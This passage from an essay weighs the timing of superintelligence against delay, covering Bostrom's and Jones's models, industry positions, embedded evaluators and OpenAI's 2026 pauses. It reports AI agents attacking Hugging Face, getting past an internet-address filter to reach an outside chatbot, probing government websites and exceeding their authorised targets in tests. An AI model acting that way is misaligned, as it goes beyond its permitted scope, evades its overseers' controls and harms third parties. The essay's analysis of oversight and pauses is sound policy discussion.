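In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out that balance for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so he considers not building it dangerous too.

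An average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

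This holds for any *x* below 97%. But developers can also wait while safety work makes a launch less dangerous. If the risk shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, the wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

*t* = (1 / *k*) × ln(*p* × (*m* + *k*) / (*m* − *n*))

Here *p* is the risk today, *m* is the current yearly death rate (1/40) and *n* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The speed of safety work is *k*, which equals −ln(1 − *g*) if the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year. When the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best. The next table applies the formula to several cases.

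| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

For a risk of 50%, the wait is longest when safety work goes at a moderate pace, because slow work achieves too little to justify waiting and fast work is soon finished.

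When the risk is fairly low, Bostrom's formula implies that another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 2.4 percentage points. That is close to the break-even for *L* = 50, although a disaster in his model deprives each person of about 1,400 years of life. The break-even is this high because anyone who dies while waiting loses those 1,400 years too, and each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance of death. The much lower break-even for *L* = 1,000 applies only if a delay postpones the benefits without causing anyone to miss them. This distinction explains most of the difference between Bostrom's two papers. If all possible people count equally, others take the place of those who die waiting, so very little is lost by the delay.

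The result depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months, but it would be almost 11 years if superintelligence added only 20 years of life. In one of Bostrom's variations, which values each future year 3% less than the one before, the 8 months becomes 2.6 years. Bostrom says an anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence could make a much longer delay worthwhile, because people could then live through it.

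Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so he has the same personal stake as Bostrom but reaches the opposite conclusion.

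Bostrom recommends both speed and delay, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to quickly build a system that could become superintelligent, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers build the system, because they can then study the real system and use its help.

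A late pause protects people only if the system does no serious harm before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a pause between testing and release would have come too late. Bostrom's plan therefore requires very good containment while the system is new and least understood.

### Higher incomes and longer lives

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but also carries a fixed yearly risk of killing everyone. It is worth running for another year as long as

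yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

with the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. With a yearly risk of 1%, people should run the AI until the value of a year of life reaches 10. With a risk of 2%, they should stop at once, because 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

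How soon the value of life reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists express with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that incomes must grow 55-fold before it reaches 10. This takes 40 years, during which the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as income grows. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when incomes are 57% higher and the total risk is 4%.

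In his second model, people take the whole risk at once when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is a world in which incomes grow by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite income at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

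When γ is 2, even infinite income justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, since people who are already rich gain little from more income. Longer lives justify far more risk. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary death are "in the same units", so fewer ordinary deaths can directly offset some extinction risk. With γ at 2 and infinite income, giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double.

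Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and says he wants to show how the answer depends on the assumptions, not to settle whether to stop. His models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although extinction would also end everything people hope to pass on.

The original model leaves out the possibility of waiting while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include it in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in his code and said that a pause is worthwhile in some cases under the corrected version. If one programming error can change the advice, policymakers should not rely heavily on any single calculation like this.

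Both Bostrom and Jones find that large risks are worth taking mainly when AI greatly lengthens life. There is still little evidence that it will, since even the AI-designed lung drug rentosertib has shown only an early sign of benefit. Neither compares supervised with unsupervised AI development. If supervised AI can find most of the same treatments a little later, the only gain from removing human supervision is getting them sooner, and the added risk has to be weighed against that smaller gain.

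### What people in the debate want

Jeff Clune is an AI researcher and a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he gives three reasons for building it. He believes superintelligence could cure all diseases and create great abundance, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He also thinks humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should take part. Finally, he wants to use self-improving methods for safety. He and his colleagues have already built systems that automatically search AI models for dangerous weaknesses so that developers can repair them.

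The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a careful company may make self-improving AI safer but also adds a competitor and may make the technology arrive sooner. Clune does not estimate which effect is larger. His third reason is stronger, but it supports using AI to test AI, which developers can do while people decide what to build and release.

Dean Ball also argues in Hyperdimensional that safety work needs AI. He writes that every leading developer relies on it to monitor agents and strengthen security, and that making AI safe might be impossible without it. This is one of his reasons for opposing a ban on using AI to improve AI. But he wants people to control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", and he supports laws to enforce this worldwide. He would also require the largest companies to admit outside evaluators, disclose worrying incidents, keep their systems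 secure and undergo audits. These requirements would reveal a loss of control, but someone would still need the authority to stop the work.

*RSI Is the New AGI*, from The Batch, a newsletter by the education company DeepLearning.AI, is more optimistic. It calls even a temporary global pause a bad idea, and argues that fully self-improving AI is distant and that exaggerated fears threaten the good AI can do. It favors regulating dangerous applications and improving the underlying technology as quickly as possible. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power, which are a reason to expect a long wait.

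If the editors are right that the danger is remote, a general pause would give up real benefits to prevent it. But a rule against removing people from AI development would then sacrifice little, because AI could not yet do the work alone. The editors' distinction between applications and technology also misses harms from models still in research, since nobody had turned OpenAI's research model into an application when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

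Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow down or pause AI development, so that safety research and institutions can keep up. The company expects it would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in the lead. An agreement between several companies and countries would have more effect, but training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and earlier arms-control systems took decades to build. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

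These obstacles are real, but they also make the position convenient for Anthropic, which can keep developing at full speed until a verification system exists. If an agreement delayed the most advanced AI by a year or two, it would have to lower the chance of disaster by 2 to 4 percentage points to break even at *L* = 50, or by 0.1 to 0.2 points at *L* = 1,000.

Dario Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei has also made some of the boldest predictions about AI's benefits for medicine, so doubt about those benefits is not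 his reason for wanting a slower pace.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, objects to the goal itself. In the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, he calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argues that AI works much faster than people, so development speeds up as AI does more of it, and he sees Anthropic's data as a sign that full autonomy is getting closer. But the data come from the company itself, and the jobs that people still do may be the hardest to hand over. His warning doesn't depend on when full autonomy arrives, because people can't correct a process that runs too fast for them to follow.

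None of these people argues for removing supervision entirely, and other enthusiasts also want limits. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants a superintelligence that stays "within limits" and lacks a high degree of autonomy. OpenAI is working towards an automated researcher but says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. It also says that whether to proceed must depend on human control and democratic choice.

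Elon Musk comes closer to the opposite view. He has said that xAI might fully automate the making of its models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. But this is a forecast, and he gives no reason why people should leave the process. The most direct arguments for removing people come from engineers with narrower aims. MetaRSI / RSI2 and the software company StrongDM both aim to remove a delay, but neither has shown that removing people from the entire development of a leading AI model is safe.

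### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The remaining disagreement is largely about where in the process people should be. If they had to approve every change, work would be slow and they would probably stop reading closely. Developers could instead place people where a short delay might prevent the most harm.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an outside organisation and can see models before their release. Development continues while the evaluator watches, so the arrangement causes little delay and, by the break-even rule, has to prevent very little harm to be worthwhile. ANI reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

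METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are the closest example so far. Anthropic's redactions show that such an arrangement can leave a company's managers better informed than the public. An evaluator who cannot intervene is not even on the loop. To be in the loop, the evaluator would need the authority to hold up a training run or release. The evaluator's mistakes would then do more harm, since a false alarm could stop the whole company.

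### Safety cases before training

The attack on Hugging Face took place before any release, so some decisions have to be made before then. A developer could require a safety case, like the one Waymo maintains for its cars, before each large training run. It would list what the agents can reach, which monitors are on, what would stop the run and who may restart it. This list might have exposed the inactive monitors and unchecked internet access behind several of the 2026 incidents.

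Suppose a company starts four large runs a year and each needs a two-week review. If no other work can go on during the reviews, they delay the company by eight weeks a year. At *L* = 50, each year's reviews must then lower the chance of disaster by about 0.3 percentage points to break even. The delay would be shorter if staff wrote the safety case while they prepared the run.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. Bostrom warns that badly designed rules could produce "safety theater", which adds burdens without reducing the real risks. Waymo's release process did not keep the company from releasing software that drove past school buses. A reviewer has to be able to check the safety case against the actual system, for instance by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox.

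### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

The second stop was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run. By 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed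 American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop without waiting for an international agreement. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a company with a lead of only a few months cannot pause for long. OpenAI's pauses also met only some of Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause. They had a trigger, but the condition for resuming was OpenAI's own confidence, and OpenAI itself judged whether that condition was met.

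### Deciding what to release

Before a release, people can still act on test results. Bostrom models a developer who starts with no idea how dangerous a new system is, and so treats seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. The system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its true risk. The average risk is 50% before any test, and it falls to about 20% after one pass or rises to about 80% after one failure, ignoring any safety work in between. A developer who responds to the results can launch early after several passes and wait after failures, which works better than fixing a date in advance.

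Real tests can give conflicting results. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its normal safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra, tested by AISI with its hacking filters off, carried out an unrequested attack on forbidden targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences between the tasks, settings and versions could explain why the two tests rank the models in opposite orders, but someone who saw only OpenAI's test would have been too reassured.

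OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company dropped the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra's good results evidently did not guarantee that its successor would also do well.

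OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved version, the public waited at most about seven weeks longer for a new flagship. Even if the decision to shelve that version had delayed all of AI's benefits by seven weeks, reducing the chance of disaster by less than 0.3 percentage points would have been enough to offset the delay at *L* = 50. The actual loss was much smaller, since people could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. How much danger the decision removed depends on whether GPT-6.2 Astra reliably stays within the limits that its predecessor overstepped, which the release alone does not establish.

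InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests. Subscribers and outside programmers can now use the model, so they also decide what it helps to build.
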